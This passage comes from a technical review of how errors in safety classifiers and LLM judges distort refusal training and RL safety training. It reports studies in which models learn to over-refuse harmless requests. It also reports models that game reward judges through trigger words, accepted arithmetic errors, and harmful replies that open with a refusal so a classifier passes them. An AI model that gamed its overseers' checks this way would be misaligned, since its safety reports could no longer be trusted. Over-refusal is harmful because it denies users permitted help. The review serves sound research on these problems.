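Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what those neighbours have in common. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, as well as 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped details such as the filing cabinet. When the training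 also included ordinary instructions with answers, it still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the loose paraphrases.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful ones. These responses were either a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of the danger, or both. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both, 48% with the stock refusal alone, and 71% with the explanation alone.

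Much of the drop in compliance comes from repeating the same phrase, whatever the phrase means. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", followed by the explanation, compliance was 44%. It rose to 55% with fifteen different refusal phrasings, still well below 71%.

Another of their experiments approximates false positives triggered by a keyword. They added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and then tested the model on 50 harmless questions containing that word. Compliance fell from 80% to 70% for "drug", from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they attached the refusals to other words, so most of that drop was not specific to the keyword. For "kill", compliance fell by only three questions. Still, the pattern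 suggests that a classifier whose errors are concentrated on requests containing a particular word could teach a model to refuse such requests.

Classifier labels may also encourage stock phrases. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response often stopped WildGuard from flagging it. A refusal that explains why a request is dangerous has to mention the danger, so a classifier that relies on refusal wording could flag it more often than a bare apology. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the labels would then favour the apology, which Kim and Kim found to cause more over-refusal.

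### Classifier error among other causes

All of these findings are consistent with false positives causing over-refusal, but none of them rules out other causes. Lu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Kim and Kim trained models on refusals of requests that really were harmful, and the models still refused many harmless ones. A developer who finds over-refusal in a trained model therefore cannot conclude that the classifier caused it.

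The balance of the training data can affect refusals of harmless requests more than any plausible error rate. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. Trained on refusals alone, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 10% of harmless prompts to refusing all of them within ten steps (320 examples), and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 85% in 30 steps. Adding harmless examples restored some of the models' ability to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. When 30% of the examples were refusals, Llama refused 36% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones. When 5% were, it refused 26% and 93%. The best mixture differed between models, and the amount of training was not always equal, so these figures do not show which mixture would work best in general.

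Preference pairs built from the classifier's verdicts create this imbalance on their own. Even with a perfect classifier, the data contain no pairs in which an answer to a harmless prompt beats a refusal, and false positives add pairs in which the refusal wins. The effect of these errors depends on how much other data counteracts them.

A reward function can favour caution even when every label is right. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using a reward function that was given each prompt's risk label. Refusing scored +3 on a risky prompt and −1.5 on a harmless one, while answering scored −3 and +1.5. The right choice therefore scored 6 points more than the wrong one on a risky prompt, but only 3 more on a harmless one. A model unsure whether a prompt was risky would score higher on average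 by refusing whenever the chance of risk was above one third.

In the main training set, 36% of the prompts were risky. Refusing everything would thus have earned slightly more than answering everything, and a penalty of 0.01 points per word further favoured short refusals. A much larger model judged 42.6% of the smallest model's responses to be reward hacking, meaning needless refusals, stock templates or generic answers that ignored the question, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's responses.

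Yao and colleagues then added ambiguous prompts, with a reward of 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering. The smallest model's rate rose to 48.1%. A second reward scored refusing an ambiguous prompt slightly lower than answering it, and gave credit for words that also appeared in a reference answer. The rate fell to 30.6% with ambiguous prompts and 25.5% without them. Both parts of the reward changed at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

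A cautious written policy can also cause refusals even when the classifier makes no errors. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the safety-only reward treated "controversial" responses as unsafe, so the model received no reward for answers that a looser policy would have allowed. If reviewers applying the developer's intended policy also judge such responses unsafe, a more accurate classifier would not reduce the refusals.

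The same experiment is the most relevant here because the model was trained directly on a classifier's verdicts. But a flawless classifier would also have given refusals the full reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of classifier error. Doing that would require building two sets of pairs from the same responses, one with the classifier's labels and one with trusted labels, and comparing how often the resulting models refuse harmless prompts. None of these studies made that comparison.

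The studies are hard to compare because they measure refusals differently. Lu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues count refusals by looking for set phrases, while Kim and Kim use a language model that also counts partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which uses XSTest to check that a safety gain is not just a general increase in refusals, counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. XSTest measures refusals on only 250 prompts, so a rate of 10% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. OR-Bench is larger, but the language models that checked its prompts may have let some harmful ones through, and a model would be right to refuse those.

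### Putting refusals on the rejected side

The most direct remedy is to add pairs for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one, as NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano does. In the invented example, the classifier passes 950 of the 1,000 helpful answers. If the developer pairs each of these with a refusal and adds them to the surviving pairs, about 951 pairs favour answering and 50 favour refusing. This changes the odds from 53 to 1 in favour of refusing, to 19 to 1 in favour of answering.

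This works only if the 50 wrongly flagged answers resemble the other 950. If they are instead the only answers about doses of medicine, none of the added pairs cover that subject, and the only pairs that do are the 50 that favour refusing. People would then have to review the flagged answers to harmless prompts, or the developer could at least drop any pair that favours refusing a harmless prompt.

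Zbib and colleagues tested this pair design with DPO. They started from models that had already received mixed safety training, and used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the data always ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, one version of the data ranked two helpful answers against each other, and the other ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The table gives the shares of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

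| Model | Before DPO | Two helpful answers | Refusal rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 17.3% / 88.0% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 28.3% / 94.5% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.8% / 85.7% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 14.7% / 90.3% | 13.8% / 89.4% |

Using refusals as the rejected responses to harmless prompts made little difference compared with ranking two helpful answers, and Llama refused more harmless prompts than before. One likely reason is that the harmless prompts came from a general collection and seldom looked dangerous, so the model would already have preferred to answer them. DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

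Xue and colleagues' results support this explanation. They compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 248 harmless examples based on their cleaned-up harmful requests. They used supervised training, in which the model imitates given responses, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Training | Harmless data | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | JailbreakBench harmless prompts refused | SORRY-Bench harmful prompts not refused |
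|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% | 10% | 86% |
| Supervised | Alpaca | 99.9% | 96% | 1% |
| Supervised | Matched | 59% | 56% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 98% | 67% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 57% | 18% | 25% |

A few well-chosen harmless examples reduced refusals of harmless requests far more than thousands of ordinary ones did, but they also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. With reinforcement learning, the share of harmful prompts it did not refuse rose from 8% to 25%.

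These figures overstate the extra harm, since a response without a refusal phrase may still be safe. Human reviewers checked a sample of the Arabic models' responses for Zbib and colleagues and found 44 responses to harmful prompts with no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful or helped with the request, and the others were mostly confused answers or refusals mixed with other content. If the same share applied to Qwen 2.5 3B, the fall in its refusals of harmful prompts from 92.8% to 86.1% would mean about four more harmful responses per hundred harmful prompts. But the fall also appeared when Zbib and colleagues ranked two helpful answers, so it did not come from rejecting refusals as such.

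Mistakes in sorting the prompts cause another problem. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 prompts sorted as harmless are really harmful, and the model gives a harmful answer to each. If the classifier misses 38% of harmful answers, as Llama Guard 3 did on WildGuardTest, about eight pairs will rank a harmful answer above a refusal. Using the classifier's verdicts alone would hardly ever produce such a pair.

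Finding refusals to use as rejected responses is also not trivial. On WildGuardTest, the middle-sized Qwen3Guard model detected 98% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as refusals was not a refusal. A developer who rejected every response with that label would reject some real answers. Refusal templates avoid this problem, but a model trained to reject a few templates may learn to refuse in other words.

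When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the supervised training data, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell only from 66% to 47%. They then used the same prompts in a separate stage before safety training, which made the model's internal representations of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts less alike. Refusals fell to 29%, and the share of safe responses to toxic prompts fell from 95% to 94%. For Llama 3 8B, refusals fell from 41% to 15% and safe responses from 93% to 91%. The method also slightly lowered both models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Developers can use it to limit the spread of refusals, but they need prompts that somebody has already sorted correctly.

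### Requiring helpfulness

Another remedy is to make an answer's helpfulness count. The Qwen team's second reward used a helpfulness score for safe answers, but capped the reward at −5 for refusals and at −10 for unsafe responses. Suppose an answer to a harmless prompt has a helpfulness score h, and the classifier flags it with probability s. If the classifier always passes a refusal, and both caps apply in full, the answer earns more on average when

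(1 − s)h − 10s > −5

or s < (h + 5)/(h + 10). With h = 0, the answer wins unless the classifier flags it more than half the time. With the safety-only reward, by contrast, any false positives at all put it behind a refusal.

The same formula applies to harmful answers that the classifier misses, because the helpfulness score may reward them for giving the user what they asked for. If the classifier misses more than a third of harmful answers with h = 5, training favours those answers over refusals. With the safety-only reward, a harmful answer can at best score the same as a refusal. A helpfulness condition therefore protects harmless answers from scattered false positives, but it increases the danger when the classifier consistently misses a kind of harm. A developer can reduce this danger by applying the condition only to prompts that people have judged harmless.

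Kim and Kim's results suggest another condition, that refusals should explain the danger of the particular request rather than rely on stock phrases. Responses with request-specific explanations raised Llama's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts to 80%, from 39% with a stock refusal followed by an explanation. Llama's compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 2% to 4% on one test set and from 2% to 5% on another. Mistral 7B's compliance with them rose from 1% to 6% and from 0% to 8%.

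### Raising the threshold on harmless prompts

A developer can also demand stronger evidence before flagging a response to a harmless prompt, such as a harm probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. This reduces the number of wrong pairs but may not change which response they favour. If the higher threshold cuts the flag rate from 5% to 1% for answers and from 0.1% to 0.02% for refusals, the odds in favour of refusing are still about 50 to 1. About 10 pairs in 1,000 remain instead of 51, so they have less influence among the other training data, but ideal DPO would still learn nearly the same preference. When the classifier's verdict is the reward, the higher threshold helps more reliably, because it cuts the difference in average reward from 0.049 to 0.01.

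The higher threshold also lets through harmful responses with middling scores. Qwen3Guard's loose mode illustrates this tradeoff. It treats controversial responses as safe, which can only reduce false positives and increase misses. For the largest model, loose mode raised the F1 score on XSTest's responses from 92.1 to 93.7, but lowered it from 70.5 to 64.2 on SafeRLHF, another set of responses, where the added misses evidently outweighed the avoided false positives. If a developer uses the higher threshold only for harmless prompts, the added misses are limited to harmful responses to those prompts and responses to harmful prompts misclassified as harmless. Disguised harmful prompts are the most likely to be misclassified this way, and the classifier then applies its most lenient standard to them.

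## Missed harm when the model is trained by reinforcement learning against the classifier

When the classifier's verdict is the reward, a harmful response that it passes earns as much as a safe one. The damage depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of safe responses and misses half of the harmful ones (a = 0.10, b = 0.50). If the misses are random, 1,000 harmful responses of any kind earn about 500 rewards, while 1,000 safe responses earn about 900, so training moves the model away from harm. But if the classifier always passes some kinds of harmful response and always flags the others, 1,000 responses of the kinds it passes earn 1,000 rewards, more than safe responses do. Drawing more samples doesn't expose this blind spot, because the classifier passes those kinds every time.

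*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. Averaging over many responses removes the noise but not the bias, and a model can raise its score by producing responses that the judge overrates.

### How much harm remains

Let q be the share of unsafe responses before training. Out of all responses, the classifier passes a share qb that are unsafe and a share (1 − q)(1 − a) that are safe. If training removes every flagged response and leaves the proportions among the passed ones unchanged, the share of unsafe responses afterwards is

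qb / [qb + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

With q = 0.2, the formula gives the 1.1% mentioned earlier for Llama Guard 3's error rates on the JailbreakBench sample (a = 0.12, b = 0.04) and the 12% for ShieldGemma's (a = 0.10, b = 0.50). If the misses were random, J would be positive for both classifiers, and training without a KL penalty would keep reducing harm towards zero.

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the formula should be applied to each type of prompt separately. Suppose again that a quarter of the prompts are harmful and draw an unsafe response 80% of the time, while the rest never do. The average q is still 0.2. On the harmful prompts, 15% of responses would remain unsafe with Llama Guard 3's rates and 69% with ShieldGemma's. Over all prompts, that is 3.8% and 17%, compared with 20% before training, so training on ShieldGemma's verdicts would reduce the harm only slightly.

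The classifier passes everything that a model trained this way writes. Therefore, a is 0, b is 1 and J is 0 on these responses, although the classifier has not changed. A developer who monitors training only through the classifier would conclude that the model had become perfectly safe.

The real outcome can be better than the formula predicts, because a model that learns to avoid flagged harm may also avoid similar harm that the classifier misses. It can also be worse. Suppose a GRPO group of eight responses contains four that the classifier flags, two safe ones that it passes and two harmful ones that it misses. All four passed responses receive an advantage of +1, so training makes the missed harm more likely along with the safe responses. If some feature of the wording caused the misses, the model can learn to add that feature to harmful responses that the classifier used to flag, so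 that they pass too. In the worst case, every response to a harmful prompt is harmful and the classifier passes them all.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this worst case on a task where they always knew the correct answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO and a perfect answer checker to which they added one error at a time. As before, accepting wrong answers counts towards b and rejecting right ones towards a. The table shows the results for the Qwen model.

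| Error built into the checker | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% |

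Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered accuracy by three points, but accepting every answer that contained a particular word could destroy the model's ability to do the task, depending on the word. The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each one. With the polite word, the model opened its response with the word but still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every response earned a reward, it stopped learning and its accuracy levelled off. With the programming word, it wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

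To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give responses containing the trigger. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little damage, because the model stopped using them before it could benefit from the error.

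The effect also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When the programming word earned a reward only half of the time, the model did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the perfect checker. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but partly recovered after about 100 steps. A likely reason is that a right answer always earned the full reward, while a wrong answer with the trigger earned it only some of the time. If the trigger never fails, both earn the same reward. A classifier with a fixed threshold misses consistently, so its misses resemble the trigger that never fails.

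Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, b rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only answers above the true value or only answers below it. This lowered b at the start, but the trained models did worse.

Consistent false rejections were much less harmful, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An arithmetic answer can be correct in any language or format, but the easiest way for a model to avoid a safety classifier's false flags may be to refuse.

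Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

A real classifier makes many kinds of error, and a model trained against it will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which errors a model finds first when language models judge its mathematical answers. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each faulty pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited an error, the first pattern it exploited had the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. So if a model produces one kind of harm in 2% of its responses and the classifier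 misses 30% of it, training will probably reinforce that kind before one that the classifier always misses but that appears in only 0.1% of responses.

The models exploited errors only on hard problems. When the judge passes just one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, but when the judge passes seven, each gets only +0.38. In safety training, a single miss would likewise have the most influence when nearly all of the model's responses to a prompt are harmful and flagged. However, an error affects training only if the model produces responses that trigger it. The original model almost never produced the faulty patterns, so Lyu and colleagues had to train them into the starting models. In runs without this step, the model exploited no errors.

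### How the miss rate changes during training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tracked b during training without building in any errors. Wang used GRPO to train two small models to solve school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, a language model that saw the solution but no answer key. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of right answers at the start of training. The next table gives the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

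| Judge | AUC | b at the start | b in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 |

Every judge came to accept far more wrong answers. Most of these were fluent solutions with a wrong step or an arithmetic slip, rather than strange strings of symbols. The model's accuracy on new problems did not rise with its reward, and under the weakest Qwen judge it fell from 33% to 9%. A control run with correct rewards brought no clear gain for this model either, so the lack of improvement is not entirely due to the judge, but the falls under weaker judges are harder to attribute to other causes.

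The exploitation went less far when the judge was more accurate. Over 12 combinations of judge and model, the correlation between a judge's AUC and the eventual extent of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. What determines the speed of exploitation is less clear. In two comparisons planned in advance, Wang found that the combination in which the judge had the larger capability advantage over the model in training reached the exploitation threshold sooner, in one case 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner depending on the threshold. This is the opposite of what one theory predicts, which is that exploitation takes longer the more capable the judge is relative to the model. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of this capability gap from that of the judge's accuracy.

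The starting value of b is also a poor guide to its final value. Three of the judges began with b at 0.27 or 0.28 and ended anywhere from 0.76 to 0.89. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose b rose from 0.32 to 0.83 because it was judging the answers of stronger models, even though no model was trained against it. In another case they describe, incomplete software tests wrongly accepted some programs, yet the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps. Whether b rises seems to depend on whether the model can learn to produce the accepted errors reliably.

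False flags should become rarer during training, since a model can learn to avoid them. In the experiment that penalised English, a began close to 1 and fell quickly. A developer who measured a and b only once, before training, would therefore tend to overestimate a and underestimate b later in training.

### Safety judges as the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same shift in safety training. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. In a test on human-labelled responses, it passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) with a stated probability of at least 93%, and never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence.

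The researchers trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, and 40% of the prompts were harmful. They compared six rewards for responses to harmful prompts:

- one minus Jev's probability of harm;
- the same, with an added helpfulness score on all other prompts;
- Jev's yes/no verdict, worth 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise;
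- Jev's probability when it was confident, and a yes/no verdict from GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, when it was not;
- GPT-4o-mini's verdict on every response;
- one minus WildGuard's probability of harm.

On borderline and ordinary prompts, the model received a higher reward the less its response looked like a refusal. The researchers did two training runs per model with each reward, but used Jev's yes/no verdict and WildGuard only on Llama. They also did three more Llama runs with Jev's probability and different training settings.

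Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and the language model gpt-oss-120b, estimated how much harm got past the judge that supplied the reward. Neither affected training. From their labels Lee and colleagues calculated two quantities for the harmful prompts:

share of harm missed = confidently passed harmful responses / all harmful responses

amount of harm missed = confidently passed harmful responses / all responses

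The share of harmful responses that are missed is a strict version of b that counts only confident misses. The amount of missed harm is this share multiplied by the proportion of responses that are harmful, so the two can move in opposite directions. In the main Llama run with Jev's probability, the share rose from 14.3% in the first 50 steps to 18.1% in steps 150–299, according to Qwen3Guard. Over the same period, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, so the amount of missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The share rose because training reduced the harm that Jev recognised faster than the harm it missed. A rising share alone therefore doesn't show that the model is learning to exploit Jev.

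This is better than the residual-harm formula predicts. If training had removed all the harm except Jev's confident misses, about 1.6% of the responses would still have been harmful. Instead, the amount of missed harm fell by almost two-thirds, so the model evidently generalized from the harm that Jev caught to some of the harm that Jev missed.

The next table gives the results for Llama. Values separated by a slash or a semicolon come from the two runs. Missed harm is measured with Qwen3Guard, early and late in training. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and the last column gives the refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts.

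| Reward on harmful prompts | Missed harm | HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54%; 1.74 → 1.30% | 4.0 / 15.3% | 25.6 / 15.7% |
| Same, with helpfulness elsewhere | 1.25 → 0.47%; 1.43 → 0.47% | 1.7 / 3.3% | 42.8 / 22.9% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 2.41 → 3.93%; 2.00 → 3.74% | 16.3 / 16.7% | 9.0 / 24.0% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o-mini if unsure | 1.58 → 2.59%; 1.65 → 2.27% | 2.3 / 9.7% | 49.7 / 39.3% |
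| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 1.67 → 2.71%; 2.17 → 2.60% | 6.0 / 7.7% | 29.7 / 31.5% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21%; 0.16 → 0.21% | 4.0 / 6.3% | 59.1 / 19.6% |

Eleven runs across both models used Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness score. Missed harm fell in all 11 when measured by Qwen3Guard's labels, and in seven the fall was too large to attribute to chance. It fell in ten when measured by gpt-oss's labels.

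With Jev's yes/no verdict as the reward, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen a safer model and overlooked the increase in harm that Jev misses.

By gpt-oss's labels, missed harm rose in both WildGuard runs, although the runs look harmless in the table. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise began as refusals and then complied. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. The model may therefore have learned to exploit WildGuard's tendency to miss harm in responses that open with a refusal, which Feng and colleagues had measured without any training. This evidence comes from a single significant run and one reference judge, and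 nobody checked the responses by hand.

### Why the form of the reward mattered

Under a yes/no reward, a response with a 49% probability of harm earns as much as one with a 1% probability. Once a response falls below the threshold, the reward doesn't train the model to make it safer.

A probability reward can train a model to avoid a harmful response that the judge confidently passes, as long as the judge gives the alternatives a slightly lower harm probability. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. Suppose a group contains seven refusals with a harm probability of 0.01 and one harmful response with a probability of 0.06. Jev confidently passes all eight. A yes/no reward gives each of them 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.99 and the harmful response 0.94,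 so the harmful response has an advantage of −2.65. A yes/no reward would give it the same advantage if Jev had flagged only that response.

The training records support this account. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups when the reward was Jev's yes/no verdict, compared with 70–75% when it was Jev's probability. Lee and colleagues also note that, in the remaining groups, the yes/no rewards varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 0.06 for the probability rewards. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so it probably matters more that the yes/no verdict left fewer groups with differing rewards.

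If the judge ranks the responses wrongly, for example by giving a harmful one a probability of harm of 0.01 and the safe ones 0.06, the same mechanism pushes the model equally strongly towards harm. A probability reward thus shrinks the blind spot to the cases in which the judge gets the order wrong. Wang's judges also gave graded rewards, and the models exploited them heavily, but those judges had an AUC of between 0.68 and 0.89 before training, whereas Jev's was 0.95 on WildGuardTest. The tasks also differ, because a chatbot can always earn a high safety score by refusing, while a small model cannot always solve the mathematics problem.

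The evidence that the reward's form caused the rise is limited. In the four runs that used GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts on Llama, missed harm also rose, though not significantly. It fell slightly in the corresponding Qwen runs. Missed harm, as measured by gpt-oss's labels, rose by only 0.6 and 0.7 points in the two Llama runs that used Jev's yes/no verdict. Nobody tested that verdict on Qwen.

The rise also varied by subject. With Jev's yes/no verdict, missed harm on medical and mental-health prompts grew by 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on all other prompts. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's labels do not confirm it. If it is real, an average over all harmful prompts would largely hide it, because only a tenth of those prompts concerned health.

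### Refusals and the pressure to be helpful

Rewards that reduced missed harm sometimes made the models refuse more often. When the reward was Jev's probability, Qwen's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and to 76.9% in the other, while Llama's fell. With WildGuard as the judge, Llama's refusal rate ended at 59.1% in one run and 19.6% in the other, so two runs with the same reward can differ more than two different rewards do.

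These refusals probably arose because the model learned to refuse harmful prompts and then also refused harmless prompts that resemble them. False flags on harmless prompts can't be the cause, because the harm score counted only on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward penalised refusing.

Adding a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts improved the answers. Llama's responses beat the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons, up from 23% and 34% with Jev's probability alone. Missed harm still fell in all four runs that used this score, on both models.

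Rewarding helpfulness on harmful prompts may be riskier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a model trained with a combined reward that does this, with Qwen3Guard as the safety judge. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the trained model's responses safe, up from 64.7%, but a much larger language model rated only 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. By WildGuard's ratings, training removed about 95% of the unsafe responses, but by the larger model's ratings, it removed only about 74%. One explanation is that the helpfulness reward led the model to harmful answers that both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard miss. But WildGuard and the larger model may also differ in what they count as unsafe, and the report gives no human labels that would show which explanation is right.

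### What people thought of the missed responses

Every estimate of missed harm in the Jev study depends on another automatic judge. To check these estimates, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used Jev's probability as the reward and a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of these were harmful by the final human label, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. The figures above count only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label as harm, and two of the 18 responses with that label in this group were harmful.

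The true amount of missed harm may therefore be much smaller than Qwen3Guard's labels suggest. If only one in nine of its confident misses is really harmful, the 0.54% at the end of the main run becomes 0.06%. But the human labels are uncertain too. The two people's labels had a Cohen's κ of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third of the 60 responses were judged harmful by at least one of them, and they never both judged a confident miss harmful. Much of Jev's blind spot seems to consist of responses that people also disagree about. Stronger automatic judges would not have helped much, since they caught at most one of the ten confident misses whose final label was harmful.

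The check does not settle the main comparison between rewards. It covered only the end of training, so it cannot confirm that missed harm fell, and it included no responses from the runs with the yes/no reward or WildGuard. The direction of each change is still right if Qwen3Guard overestimates missed harm equally at every stage, but some of the rises and falls could be artefacts if training changes the kind of response that Qwen3Guard wrongly labels harmful.

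### Steering responses away from the threshold

Many companies run a safety classifier as a filter after training, and Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, design their reward for that situation. Training a model to get past the filter tends to produce responses just on the safe side of the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, instead rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

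reward = usefulness score + |p − 0.5|

where p is the classifier's probability of harm. A clearly harmful response therefore earns the same bonus as a clearly safe one, because the filter will block it.

Suppose that as p rises, showing a response to the user becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable, and that the threshold is the value of p at which the two are equally valuable. The value of the better option is then lowest at the threshold and never falls as p moves away from it in either direction.

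Ball and Haupt trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, and had GPT-4.1 rate the combined output of model and filter. Harmfulness scores fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose slightly for three models and fell for the largest, though that drop could be due to chance. When they dropped the usefulness score, the larger models did about as well, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything. With ShieldGemma 2B as the classifier and no usefulness score, Qwen2.5-7B became less harmful but also much less helpful. Each result comes from a single training run, with responses limited to 96 tokens (about 70 words).

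Ball and Haupt tested only the combined system, so their results do not show how safe the models would be without the filter. One of their variants suggests that the models could be dangerous on their own. This variant rewarded high harm probabilities whenever the prompt looked unsafe, to make the responses easier for the filter to catch. The models refused less and wrote more explicitly harmful responses, some of which got past the filter, and the harmfulness score of the largest model's system rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

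Boundary Guidance can reduce misses near the threshold, but it doesn't protect against confident ones. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that a model might produce more of any harm that the classifier confidently misses. A harmful response that the classifier scores at p = 0.01 receives a bonus of 0.49 out of a possible 0.50, and the filter then lets it through to the user.

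## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

A developer who has measured the error rates a and b can try to cancel the classifier's errors arithmetically, without changing any labels. Statisticians worked out how to do this for ordinary classification, and researchers later adapted the method to preference pairs and rewards. The corrections use average error rates, so they are exact only for random errors.

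### An unbiased label from a noisy one

Let z be 1 if a response is truly unsafe and 0 if it is safe. (It no longer stands for a raw score.) Let z̃ be the classifier's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The average verdict is a for safe responses and 1 − b for unsafe ones. Subtracting a and dividing by J moves these averages to 0 and 1:

ẑ = (z̃ − a) / (1 − a − b)

With Llama Guard 3's error rates on the JailbreakBench sample (a = 0.12, b = 0.04), a flag becomes 1.048 and a pass becomes −0.143. Neither number makes sense as a label for one response, but they average out to 0 over many safe responses and to 1 over many unsafe ones.

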